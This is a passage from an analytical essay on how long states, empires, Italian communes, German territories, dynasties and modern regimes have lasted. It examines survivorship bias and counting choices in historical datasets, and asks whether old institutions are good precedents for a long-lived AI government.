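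The curves fit well, but they cannot show that empires are bound to decline. Any positive α makes the territory shrink after its peak, and all 14 empires had shrunk, so this is another sample chosen by its outcome. The authors also smoothed the data by removing some abrupt losses, which they took to be artefacts of record-keeping. One of these, the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, was real, because Brazil declared its independence in 1822.

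### States that left no record

The data may show few early collapses because states that collapsed early left too little evidence for anyone to count them. Wand (2024) explores this possibility in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*. Archaeologists may never find a state that collapsed within a few years. Historians may know of one but classify it as an uprising or a revolutionary period, as they might the English Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years. The Seshat team mostly sampled societies at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted twenty years had a one in five chance of existing on a sampling date. Otherwise, it entered the data only if someone added it deliberately.

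Wand supposes that the true hazard, λs, is constant, so that the number of states with a lifespan of t years is proportional to e^(−λs·t). A state with that lifespan gets into the records with probability 1 − e^(−λp·t), where λp measures how quickly a state becomes likely to leave a trace. This probability is close to zero for the briefest states and close to one for the longest. The lifespans that researchers observe are therefore proportional to

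e^(−λs·t) × (1 − e^(−λp·t))

This curve starts at zero, peaks at t = ln(1 + λp/λs)/λp, and then falls. The share of all states that enter the records is λp/(λs + λp).

A hypothetical example shows how closely the effect of missing records can resemble ageing. Suppose that every state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, which gives a mean lifespan of 200 years, and that λp is 0.01. A state that lasts a century then has a 63% chance of entering the records, and one that lasts twenty years has an 18% chance. A third of all states leave no record. The recorded states have a mean lifespan of 267 years, and calculating the hazard from them alone gives the figures in the right-hand column.

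| Age of state | True hazard per year | Hazard calculated from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| 25 | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| 400 | 0.50% | 0.49% |

The calculated hazard rises steeply for two centuries and then levels off, the same pattern that Scheffer and colleagues found, even though no state in the example becomes more likely to end as it gets older.

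Wand fitted this model to the real data. On MOROS, it did about as well as Saturating Risk, with an AIC only about 1.1 higher. Since the two models have the same number of parameters, the data are about 1.7 times as likely under Saturating Risk, a negligible advantage. On Seshat the gap was slightly larger, but Wand still considers the fit reasonable. He suggests that a model with both missing records and some real ageing might fit better than Saturating Risk.

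Wand says that none of this refutes Scheffer and colleagues, who had acknowledged a bias against areas with poorly documented states. He wanted to show that the bias could matter, and he chose his formula for the chance of discovery because it was simple. As with Wald's bombers, estimating how many states are missing requires evidence beyond the lifespans themselves. That evidence might come from places with unusually full chronicles, where few short-lived governments could have gone unrecorded. If the low early risk disappeared there, Wand's explanation would probably be right. The similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China are slight evidence against it, because written records survive much better from some of these regions than from others.

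The two explanations give nearly the same forecast for old states but very different ones for new states. In the invented example, 22% of all states end within 50 years of founding, but only 7% of the recorded ones do. Among states that have already lasted 200 years, 22% of all states and 21% of the recorded ones end within the next 50. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, a new government has "some benefit of youth" and its risk rises later. If the hazard is constant, the government faces the full risk from its first year, and its founders will underestimate that risk if they rely on the recorded cases. An AI government would start out as a new one, so the forecast for new states matters most for the argument from old institutions.

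Database rules can also exclude early failures. Kemp admitted a state to MOROS only if its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This is a sensible definition of a state, but it leaves out regimes that fell apart when their founder died, many of which must have been young. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger database of more than 1,600 political entities, compiled with help from Seshat researchers, but with rare exceptions it includes only those that lasted at least 50 years. At the hazard rate Ciliberti found, about 15% of empires would end before reaching 50 years, so researchers cannot settle what happens to young states even with a database this large.

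### Deciding when a state begins and ends

A state's lifespan also depends on who is counting. The table compares how three of the sources treat four famous cases.

| State | Arbesman's list | Ciliberti | MOROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 400 years | Just over 1,000 years | The change from republic to empire can count as an end |
| Byzantium | 350 years | Just over 1,000 years | Early and late dates where historians disagree |
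| Elam | 1,000 years | About 2,000 years | Left out |
| Venice | Outside the period | Just over 1,000 years | Left out |

Rome could also count as a single state from the founding of the republic, traditionally in 509 BC, until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. That would be one ending in about 1,960 years, or a rate of 0.05% a year. Counting the republic, the empire and Byzantium as separate states gives three endings in the same period and triples the rate. Kemp points out that one could equally date Byzantium's end to 1204, when crusaders sacked the capital and divided up its territory, or to the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the caliphates.

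Splitting states up raises the average hazard and also replaces a few very old states with a larger number of middling age. A researcher who starts a new state at every change of dynasty will therefore find few very old states and is more likely to conclude that states become more likely to fail as they age, while one who joins successive regimes will find more very old states and may conclude that states grow safer with time. Ciliberti's database has a separate entry for each Chinese dynasty, whereas Roman and colleagues join the Qing dynasty to the Republic of China and continue the series to 1979 with the territory the republic still held on Taiwan. Ciliberti thinks such choices should not matter much in a large sample, which would be true if they were random. But a rule that divides China by dynasty and keeps Byzantium whole most affects the lifespans of the longest-lived states, which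 are the ones writers cite as precedents.

Estimates of how long states last also depend on the threshold used. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in the book *More People, Fewer States* (2024), measures how long empires kept at least half of their maximum territory. The leading empires typically did so for about 180 years, but the figure drops to 100 when lesser but still major states are included. *Friday essay*, a review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, gives his average for all states as about 326 years, with a range from four years for China's Later Han dynasty to about a millennium for Byzantium. These figures are compatible because a state can lose most of its land long before it ceases to exist. The drop from 180 to 100 years suggests that a list of the most famous empires will overstate how long states in general stay powerful. The 2024 chapter also finds that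 empires have not become longer-lived over five millennia, even though the largest ones have grown much larger.

MOROS also groups different kinds of ending together. An end date may mark the collapse of a whole society, a change in the form of government, or a coup that replaced one ruling family with another. Kemp would like future versions to separate real collapses from changes of elite. That is clearly right for studying collapse, since a coup may hardly affect most people's lives. But when assessing whether a ruling body can rule stably for centuries, a coup counts as a failure even if every office survives it.

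Conquest is also a failure, and it may be the most common way for a state to end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states in the Old World. In the simulation, 30% of states collapse from within, when the elite outgrows the positions available to it, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because hardly any rival is strong enough to invade them. Great size therefore protects a state from conquest but not from internal collapse, and the paper reports that very large states in history did not last correspondingly long.

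Mergers are harder to classify. When two kingdoms unite by marriage or treaty, at least one government may disappear without anyone overthrowing it. Some states also reappear after they end. Cliopatria gives the example of Navarre, which France absorbed for a time and which later returned to the map. A researcher could record that as one state with a gap or as two shorter-lived states, and the second choice adds an early ending to the data.

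MOROS omits the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, the usual examples of lasting rule. Kemp excluded them and 28 other candidates, including the Republic of Pisa, another Italian maritime power, because he was unsure that they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. He also required a state to rule continuously over territory beyond a single city, which excludes city-states, including most of the self-governing cities that Venice's admirers would have to compare it with.

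## Self-governing cities and princely territories counted in full

The American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "most of the European efforts to build states failed". He thought that the great majority of the political units of 1500 had disappeared within a few centuries, and complained that "only the positive cases are well documented". Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024), in *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, quote Tilly and try to correct this problem for one part of Europe. Earlier research on how European states learned to raise money had concentrated on successes such as Prussia and England, which is selection on the dependent variable. Cantoni and colleagues followed every territory they could identify, year by year, whether or not it survived.

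They chose the Holy Roman Empire, a loose confederation in central Europe whose princes, bishops and free cities largely ran their own affairs under an elected emperor. They used an encyclopaedia of 2,382 German towns and cities to work out who ruled each place in every year from 1400 to 1789, and counted each ruler of at least one place as a territory. This gave 636 territories and 102,825 "territory-years", one for each year that a territory existed. The count still omits lordships too small to include a town, which were probably the easiest to absorb.

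### How the territories ended

In an average year, 0.13% of the territories disappeared through conflict, 0.06% because their rulers sold them, and 0.21% because the ruling family died out. For example, the burgraviate of Dohna lost a war with its neighbour Meissen in 1402, and the count of Henneberg-Aschach sold his last substantial lands in 1548. Together the three causes ended 0.40% of territories a year. Over 102,825 territory-years, that is roughly 410 endings, or nearly two thirds of all the territories. A steady risk of 0.40% a year gives a half-life of about 173 years. The empires Ciliberti studied, most of them vastly larger, ended at a rate of 0.34% a year.

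Someone who compared a map of 1400 with a map of 1800 would miss most of these endings. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly different dataset, Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2019) counted 361 territories in 1400 and 197 in 1800, a net loss of 164. The dataset contained 707 territories in all, so 346 must have appeared after 1400, and about 510 must have gone by 1800. At least 149 came and went between the two dates and would be on neither map.

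These figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect claimed in step 2 of the argument from old institutions, that a ruling body lasts because it does not die. About half the endings came from a ruling family dying out. Without that cause, and with the others unchanged, the yearly risk of ending falls from 0.40% to 0.19%, the half-life rises from 173 years to about 365, and the chance of lasting a thousand years rises from 2% to 15%. The true gain for a princely family would be larger, because the 636 territories include free cities and prince-bishoprics, which could not die out in this way. But some of the territories that lost their ruling family would soon have fallen to a neighbour anyway, which would reduce the gain.

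The choice of end date matters here too, because the published count stops in 1789, just before the wars that followed the French Revolution. By 1815, the German Confederation, which covered a somewhat different area, had only 39 members. Most of the territories that had survived until 1800 therefore disappeared within fifteen years, at roughly twenty-five times the earlier rate. The thousand imaginary institutions in the earlier example failed independently of one another, but real ones often share an enemy. The rulers of 1789 could not have predicted these losses from the record of the previous four centuries, which had been fairly steady.

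### What a treasury could prevent

Because the data include failures, they can show whether a feature of the surviving territories made any difference. Cantoni and colleagues focused mainly on the permanent central treasury, which contemporaries usually called a Chamber. Before Chambers existed, local offices collected a prince's dues and the court often consumed them on the spot, with little bookkeeping. A Chamber was a board of salaried officials who kept central accounts, audited the local offices and paid the prince's bills. It outlived its members, so it was a small example of the kind of undying body Harrington admired.

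Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand's *Supplement to "The Rise of Fiscal Capacity"* (2024) lists the 39 territories that set up a Chamber, from Württemberg in 1521 to the county of Reuß-Greiz in 1770. Afterwards, a territory's yearly risk of being sold fell by about 0.05 percentage points, or 84% of the average risk. Its yearly risk of disappearing through conflict fell by 0.14 points, slightly more than the average risk, which is possible because the estimate comes from a linear model that can predict risks below zero. The size of that estimate should not be taken literally, but the reduction was clearly large. A Chamber made no detectable difference to the risk that the ruling family would die out.

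That last result is a useful check, since keeping good accounts does not help a ruling family produce an heir. If Chambers had also appeared to prevent ruling families from dying out, that would have suggested that sturdier territories were more likely to set up Chambers. In the 2019 version, which included only 27 Chambers, territories with a Chamber were much less likely to lose their ruling family. That link disappeared in the later analysis, which had more cases and compared each territory with itself over time.

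Caution is still needed because large territories were more likely to set up a Chamber and had other advantages. Among the largest tenth of territories in 1521, 56% eventually set one up, compared with 6% of all territories. The researchers also could not test whether territories with a Chamber were already safer before they set it up, because all of them had, by definition, survived until then. They could run this test for territorial growth, and found no sign that growth had begun before the Chamber.

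Cantoni and colleagues' best evidence that Chambers caused the improvement comes from taxes the princes did not choose. From 1530, the Empire made each prince collect a share of its war taxes, mostly for campaigns against the Ottomans. The shares were fixed, but the total rose and fell with the Empire's needs, and a prince with good accounts could keep some of the money. Princes tended to set up Chambers just after a large demand. Since the timing of these demands had little to do with conditions inside any one territory, the researchers could use it to separate the effect of the Chamber from the qualities of the territory that adopted it.

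The duchy of Cleves-Mark shows the limits of such an office. A well-run administration made a territory more likely to survive, but it also made the territory more attractive to better-run rivals. Cleves-Mark had a Chamber from 1557, but its ruling family died out in 1609, and the rulers of Brandenburg and Palatinate-Neuburg fought over the inheritance. Brandenburg, which had set up its own Chamber in 1577 and had a claim through marriage, took the larger part and paid 600,000 florins to complete the deal.

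### Eighty-one cities without a ruling family

Self-governing cities are a closer match for Venice, because councils ran them and no family had to produce an heir. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, took all 173 cities in western Europe that had at least 10,000 inhabitants by 1500 and recorded when each gained and lost its autonomy. A city counted as autonomous if its inhabitants chose its governing bodies and those bodies controlled at least one important matter, such as taxation, justice or defence. It stopped counting as autonomous when outside intervention put a lasting end to self-rule.

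Of the 173 cities, 81 were autonomous at some point, for an average of 341 years. A quarter of the 81 lost their autonomy within 200 years, and another quarter kept it for more than 500. A steady annual risk of 0.40% gives the German territories a mean lifespan of 250 years, which would rise to about 526 without family extinction. The cities' average falls between the two. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but it seems that councils avoided the risk of family extinction while still facing many others.

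Nearly all of the 81 gained their autonomy in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Sixteen had lost it by 1300, nine of them in Italy. The table covers the rest, and two that became autonomous in the 1300s.

| Period | Autonomous cities at the start | Lost autonomy | Italian cities at the start | Lost autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300s | 63 | 13 | 21 | 7 |
| 1400s | 52 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| 1500s | 37 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
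| 1600s | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1700s | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 1800 onwards | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The losses were uneven over time. A third of the remaining cities lost their autonomy in the 1500s, but only two of 25 did in the 1600s. The risk also appears to rise with age, much as Scheffer and colleagues found for states. It averaged about 0.14% a year over the first 200 years and about 0.37% over the next 300. But the cities started at about the same time, so they were about the same age when large kingdoms began to press on them, and these data cannot separate the effects of old age from those of stronger neighbours.

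The sample also has survivorship bias. It would omit, for example, a commune that a prince crushed in 1180 and that never grew to 10,000 people. Stasavage chose larger cities partly because they had better information, yet he still rated his evidence as very limited for 18 of them. The sample therefore probably understates early losses.

For step 2, the most important fact about the 81 cities is that all of them had governing bodies that replaced their members, because Stasavage's definition required it. In many, especially in northern Europe, the outgoing magistrates chose their successors. All 81 cities eventually lost their autonomy. Replacing members may have helped them outlast princely families, but it cannot explain why some lasted 600 years and others 100.

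### Growth and stagnation

Stasavage mainly asked whether autonomy made cities prosper. Economic figures for the period barely exist, so he used population growth as a stand-in. On average, autonomous cities grew no faster than the others. When he allowed the effect to change over time, young autonomous cities grew faster than cities under princes, and old ones grew more slowly. When he compared each city with itself, the advantage became a disadvantage after 108 years. When he compared different cities, adjusting for ports, bishops and location, the change came after 160 years.

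The second version also illustrates the size of the effect with two hypothetical cities of 30,000 people each, only one of them autonomous. The autonomous city grows faster at first, peaks at about 65,000 after 250 years and then shrinks. The other overtakes it after 327 years and reaches 85,000 after 500 years.

The figure of 108 years is only approximate. In the raw data, cities in their second century of autonomy grew by an average of 42% over the century, more than any other group, although half of them grew by 11% or less. The decline is clear only from the third century of autonomy on. To check whether fast-growing cities had simply been more likely to win autonomy, Stasavage repeated the analysis with every starting date moved back a hundred years. The pattern weakened, which suggests that autonomy itself mattered.

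His explanation is that merchants and craftsmen who governed a city protected their own property and also shut out competitors. Protecting property helped trade immediately, but excluding competitors did more damage over time because new industries needed newcomers. In a small group of autonomous cities, merchants held 72% of council seats before 1300 and still held nearly 60% two centuries later. Stasavage admits that he has not shown that autonomous cities were more closed than others. Still, if he is right, the stability of these governments harmed their cities by keeping the same kind of people in control.

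Stasavage suggests that this stagnation, more than military weakness, made autonomous cities obsolete. They could borrow more cheaply than princes, which should have helped them in war. But his analysis explains population growth and does not test whether the cities that stagnated were the ones that lost their autonomy. The waves of losses in the table look more like the result of military force.

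### Italian communes and their lords

The governments most like Venice's were the communes of northern and central Italy, sworn associations of townsmen that took over local government from about 1080. In *The rise and fall of Italian city-states*, Epstein (2000) distinguishes between a commune, which ran a town under some higher authority, and a city-state, which also conducted its own foreign policy, raised armies and minted coins. Communes were common all over Europe, but city-states were rare and most did not last. By about 1400, larger states had absorbed most of those in northern Italy. In Stasavage's sample, 16 of the 30 Italian cities had lost their autonomy by then. This share is lower than Epstein's account might suggest, perhaps because the sample contains only large cities.

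Many communes lost their freedom to one of their own citizens before any foreign army arrived. Historians call such a lord a *signore* and his rule a *signoria*. Jones's *Communes and Despots* (1965) says the contest between republics and despots began around the middle of the thirteenth century, and that in most places the despots eventually won.

The table shows what happened to the eight communes whose beginnings Epstein dates. The later dates are conventional, and several are debatable because many of these cities had already had a lord for a few years and thrown him out.

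| Commune | First recorded | Lost self-rule | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremona | 1078 | 1334 | The Visconti, lords of Milan, took the city |
| Pisa | 1081 | 1406 | Florence conquered it, after a series of local lords |
| Genoa | 1098 | 1797 | The republic fell under French pressure; it had accepted foreign lords several times |
| Verona | 1107 | 1262 | The della Scala, a local family, became lords; Venice took the city in 1405 |
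| Ferrara | After 1115 | 1264 | The Este family became lords; the pope took the city in 1598 |
| Bologna | After 1115 | 1337 | Taddeo Pepoli, a rich citizen, became lord; direct papal rule followed in 1506 |
| Florence | After 1115 | 1434 | The Medici took control behind the existing offices; they became dukes in 1532 |
| Siena | After 1115 | 1555 | Imperial and Florentine troops starved it into surrender; the Petrucci family had dominated it from 1487 |

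Four of the eight cities fell to outsiders and four to lords from within. If takeovers by these lords were not counted as the end of autonomy, Verona's autonomy would last 143 years longer and Ferrara's 334. Stasavage's rule that only an outside intervention ends autonomy could have this effect, although he must have counted some lords' takeovers, or some very early conquests, to reach nine Italian losses before 1300.

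Epstein thinks the cities were vulnerable because they were so open. People rose quickly and factions multiplied, which led to something like a permanent revolution. The cities responded by restricting office to a chosen few, and when that failed, many ended up under a single ruler. In his account, a narrow oligarchy was a common remedy for disorder, and Venice was one of many cities that tried it.

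### Florence under the Medici

Lords took over openly in Verona and Ferrara. The takeover in Florence is harder to date because the republic kept its offices for most of a century. Its chief magistrates, the nine men of the Signoria, served for only two months and then had to wait before serving again. Officials drew the names of their successors from bags, so in principle no family could hold on to power.

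Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, returned from exile in 1434 and kept nearly all of this system. His allies controlled the small committee that decided which names went into the bags, and for long periods its members picked the winners by hand. When opposition grew, the regime called special councils with emergency powers. Cosimo led the Signoria just three times, for two months each. His grandson Lorenzo, who held even less formal power, created a Council of Seventy in 1480 and filled it with supporters. The Florentines drove the family out in 1494 and again in 1527, but the Medici came back both times. The Signoria lasted until 1532, when Alessandro de' Medici became duke.

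The republic therefore lasts 98 years longer if we date its end by its offices rather than by who was in charge. Only the earlier date shows how long the commune avoided control by one family, though neither is wrong.

Florence also fits poorly with Harrington's expectation that short terms and compulsory intervals out of office would keep a commonwealth healthy. Florence had both, in a stricter form than almost anywhere else. Rotation stopped anyone from keeping his seat, but it gave great power to whoever chose his successor.

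### What happens when capture counts as failure

A simple calculation shows how much a list of surviving institutions can mislead when some have been captured. Suppose that each year an institution has a 0.3% chance of ending and a 0.5% chance of capture, and that capture is permanent and does not alter the risk of ending. After t years, the share that still exists is 0.997^t, and the share that still exists and has never been captured is (0.997 × 0.995)^t.

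| Years since founding | Still exists in name | Exists and has escaped capture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 45% |
| 200 | 55% | 20% |
| 500 | 22% | 2% |

After 200 years, more than half the institutions still exist, but nearly two thirds of those survivors have been captured and serve somebody else. After 500 years, more than nine in ten survivors have been captured. A historian who studied the survivors to learn why they lasted would therefore mostly be studying captured institutions.

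These rates are invented, and they may be too high for the Italian communes. The eight cities in the table had a combined 2,600 years or so of self-rule and suffered four captures and four conquests, or about 0.16% a year for each. At those rates, 73% of cities would survive in name after 200 years, and 54% would also escape capture. The gap between these figures is smaller than under the invented rates but still substantial. The eight cities are also famous ones, and leaving out every lord who ruled for a decade and then fell makes capture look rarer than it was.

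The assumption that capture does not change an institution's risk of ending is also doubtful. A lord might end the feuds that threatened a city, or provoke a war that destroyed it. If capture made institutions last longer, the oldest survivors would be even more likely to have been captured.

### Whether Venice was different

Of Stasavage's 30 Italian cities, 27 had lost their autonomy by 1600. Two of the other three lost it in the 1700s. One must be Venice, which fell in 1797, and the other was probably Genoa. If we date the whole group from about 1150, the losses up to 1600 imply a risk of roughly 0.5% a year. At that rate, about one of the 30 cities would have reached 1797 by chance. Two or three did, so the last survivors may have been more durable than the rest, but the numbers are far too small to be sure.

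Venice's survival is much more surprising if the city is dated from 697, as its admirers will say it should be. At the same rate, a city would have only about one chance in 280 of lasting 1,100 years. But Venice had different peers in its first four centuries. Epstein describes how the duchies of Naples, Amalfi and Gaeta, on Italy's south-western coast, broke away from Byzantine rule at about the same time as Venice and governed themselves in practice. They were also ports, and Amalfi grew rich on trade with the Arab world. By 1140 the Norman rulers of southern Italy had absorbed all three.

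Around 1050, nobody could have known which of the four would last. Epstein writes that the south then seemed far better placed than the north to produce independent city-states, and that the northern communes "could have been stopped in their tracks" at several points. A writer at the time looking for a model of durable self-government might well have recommended Amalfi.

The lagoon is the best reason for thinking that Venice really was safer. No army could march into the city. In 1509, at war with a coalition that included France, the Empire and the pope, Venice lost a battle at Agnadello and then almost all of its mainland territory, but the city itself held out. Naples, Amalfi and Gaeta had no such barrier on the landward side. In Stasavage's figures, seaports kept their autonomy only 16 years longer than other cities, with a margin of error several times larger than that. This result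 is weak evidence about Venice, because an ordinary port has open country on one side and Venice was built in the water.

Venice's constitution better explains why no lord took over than why the republic survived. Genoa, another maritime republic, was notorious for revolts and repeatedly handed itself to French or Milanese rulers, yet its republic lasted until the same year as Venice's. Eleven German cities kept their autonomy beyond 1799 without a lagoon or a Venetian constitution. Stasavage finds that autonomy lasted longer in cities close to the line along which Charlemagne's heirs divided his empire in 870, where political power stayed fragmented. Each additional hundred kilometres from the line was associated with about 25 fewer years of autonomy. Weak neighbours may have helped those cities stay autonomous more than good laws did.

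Yet Venice avoided capture by a single family, unlike most of its peers. Harrington challenged Hobbes to name one sedition in Venice, but there had been at least two. Bajamonte Tiepolo, a nobleman, led an armed rising in 1310, and in 1355 the Venetians beheaded their doge, Marino Faliero, for plotting to make himself a prince. The councils dealt with both, which is evidence in their favour. But restricting power to a narrow group was not enough by itself. In Siena, a law of 1287 reserved seats on the ruling council, the Nine, for merchants and men like them, and the Nine fell in 1355, after 68 years.

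Venice had both the lagoon and the constitution, so its history cannot show how much each contributed to its survival. If the councils kept Venice going, another government could copy them, but it would have to copy their turnover of members and their readiness to execute a doge as well as their permanence. If the lagoon did, that explains the city's long life but leaves other governments nothing to copy. The lagoon did not save Venice in May 1797, when, with Bonaparte's army on its shore, the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

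## How long rulers, dynasties, regimes and constitutions last

Venice and the papacy, the two favourite precedents for stable rule, lasted for centuries under leaders who held office only briefly. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023), which covers the years since 1354, reports that doges reigned for a median of six years and popes for nine, compared with 27 years for other rulers in southern Europe. Electors usually chose old men. The median doge took office at 70 and the median pope at 64.

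The closer precedents for an AI system that kept its office indefinitely are individual rulers, and the families, parties and juntas that have held power within a state. Researchers have counted these too, and they have typically lasted much less time than the states they governed.

### Emperors and dynasties in China

China had emperors for more than two thousand years, but few of them kept the throne for long. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that reigns from 221 BC to AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. A reign had about a 7% chance of ending each year and lasted about 14 years on average.

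The length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age when it began, which is surprising because older people are more likely to die. A mixture of child emperors with long to live and old emperors with little time left might have produced a curve that looked exponential. The researchers ran two further tests of this explanation and still concluded that reign lengths were exponentially distributed. In their view, even a stable society does not need a stable ruler.

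The rate at which reigns end probably does not stay constant for very long reigns. *The Curse of Long-Ruling Autocrats* (Wang 2022) counts almost 300 emperors. If their reigns had a half-life of 10 years, about four should have lasted more than 61 years, but none did. The longest was the 61-year reign of the Kangxi Emperor, who came to the throne as a child in 1661. Ageing limited the longest reigns, but illness, rivals and invaders presumably ended most reigns before old age could, so ageing hardly affects the overall curve.

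A dynasty avoids that ceiling because it replaces its members, as Venice's Great Council did, though only from one family. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, fitted the lifespans of 31 Chinese and 28 Egyptian dynasties to a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. The hazard at age t is

h(t) = C × m × t^(m−1)

where C sets the overall level of risk and m determines how the risk changes with age. If m is 1, the hazard is constant, and if m is greater than 1, it rises. For China, m came out at 0.999. A Chinese dynasty therefore had about a 1% chance of ending each year however old it was, which gives a half-life of 67 years. This is three times the rate at which the empires studied by Ciliberti ended. For Egypt, m was 1.423, and the yearly risk rises from about 0.3% at age 10 to 1.2% at age 200.

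Chen and colleagues then merged the two groups, obtained an m of 1.15, and described the collapse of dynasties as an ageing process. They justified the merger with tests that found no significant difference between the groups' means or variances, but with only about 30 dynasties in each group, such tests could easily miss a real difference. The Chinese dynasties on their own show neither ageing nor a low early risk. Because China's historians recorded even dynasties that lasted a few years, this gives weak support to Wand's suggestion that other lists of states show a low early risk only because records are missing. The support is weak because Scheffer and colleagues did find ageing among Chinese states in their own data.

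Famous cases can also give a misleading impression of how long Chinese dynasties lasted. The four longest-lived dynasties on the Chinese list, the Western Han, Tang, Ming and Qing, lasted 273 years on average, but the mean for all 31 is 98 years, and 18 of them lasted less than 60. Even these figures are too favourable, because the list omits the Qin, which unified China in 221 BC and fell in 207 BC, and its 231 years for the Western Han must include the rule of Wang Mang, a usurper who founded his own dynasty.

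### Kings and their heirs

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why succession endangers a ruler whether or not he names an heir. If he names no successor, his supporters cannot count on any reward for their loyalty after his death, and they may start preparing for a succession struggle while he is still alive. If he does name one, he gives that person a motive to overthrow him and, before long, the means. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, largely solves both problems because everyone knows who the next king will be and the heir is young enough to wait.

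Kokkonen and Sundell tested this idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. They compared primogeniture with election, in which the nobility chose a king, usually from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passed to the ruler's next brother. The last two columns of the table give rates calculated from their figures for depositions and mean reigns.

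| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Mean reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule | Other exits per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Murders, coups and civil wars accounted for nearly all the difference in the length of monarchs' reigns under the three rules. Monarchs died or left the throne from other causes at much the same rate under all three.

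When Kokkonen and Sundell adjust for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the advantage of primogeniture is smaller, but the risk of deposition is still 63% lower than under election. In a stricter comparison between different periods in the same state, the risk is 66% lower. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were also about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. This last figure is harder to interpret, because a king's enemies had good reason to pass over his son.

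The way the study classifies laws introduces some survivorship bias because it leaves out some of the worst failures. A new succession law counted only if it later produced a successor who kept the throne for at least a year. If a king proclaimed primogeniture and his son fell within months, the law did not count as primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell introduced this test to exclude laws that existed only on paper, and they found much the same pattern when they used long periods of father-to-son succession in practice.

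States that practised primogeniture were also more likely to survive. Of the 19 that practised it throughout, ten still existed at the end of the period and only one was conquered. The other eight merged with other states, mostly because one ruler inherited both. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. However, most of those nine lay in the path of Ottoman or Mongol armies, and a different rule of succession might not have saved them. A later book by the same researchers and a colleague, which they summarise in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, covers 27 monarchies and finds that both dynasties and reigns lasted longer under primogeniture.

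But primogeniture cannot have started the trend towards longer reigns in Europe, because it spread only in the twelfth century, hundreds of years after reigns began to lengthen. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared western Europe with the Muslim world. Rulers in the two regions lasted about equally long in the eighth century, but after that European kings came to last longer. They attribute this to feudalism, because a king who depended on local lords for soldiers had to bargain with them, and lords who had won privileges had something to lose by overthrowing him. Sultans who relied on slave soldiers from abroad had less need to bargain. Kokkonen and Sundell's results support this only in part. States with a parliament had about half the risk of deposition of states without one, but within the same state, a king was no safer in centuries when a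 parliament met.

### Dictatorships since 1946

Few modern dictators have an accepted line of succession. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz followed the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran had one regime under two shahs from 1925 to 1979 and another after the clergy took over.

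Military regimes were the most fragile. About 13% of them ended each year, a half-life of five years. About 2% of monarchies ended each year, a half-life of 34 years. Many monarchies had already fallen before the count began in 1946, so the half-life of those that remained is probably longer than that of monarchies in general.

Leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, a leader lasted about seven years on average before someone removed him, half as long as the average regime. This gap depended on the type of regime. In personal dictatorships, where one man controlled both policy and appointments, leaders and regimes fell at similar rates. Ruling parties changed their leaders somewhat more often than monarchies did, but the regime usually survived.

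This is good modern evidence for step 2 of the argument from old institutions. A party that can replace its leader tends to outlast him, while a personal regime often falls when he does. But in a later book, *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz report that concentrating power in one man made party-led regimes less durable and military-led ones more durable. Military regimes may differ because officers who share power can use their troops against one another.

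What is counted matters as much here as it did for states. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating each change of leader as the end of a regime makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are. Counting only transitions to democracy makes them look twice as durable as they are, because more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

### Democracies and written constitutions

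Democracies can also end without any visible break. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), the political scientist Milan Svolik separated democracies that fell to military coups from those that their own elected leaders dismantled. The risk of a coup dropped sharply after a democracy had survived for some time, but the risk of a takeover by its elected leader did not clearly fall. When an elected leader takes over, the offices of government usually remain, as they did in Florence under the Medici.

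Leaders who already hold office and manipulate the system to stay there also seem to last longer than leaders who come to power in a coup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation by Zhu, compares the two groups using data from 1945 to 2024 and reports that coup leaders had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a leader who overstays must already have survived one period in office.

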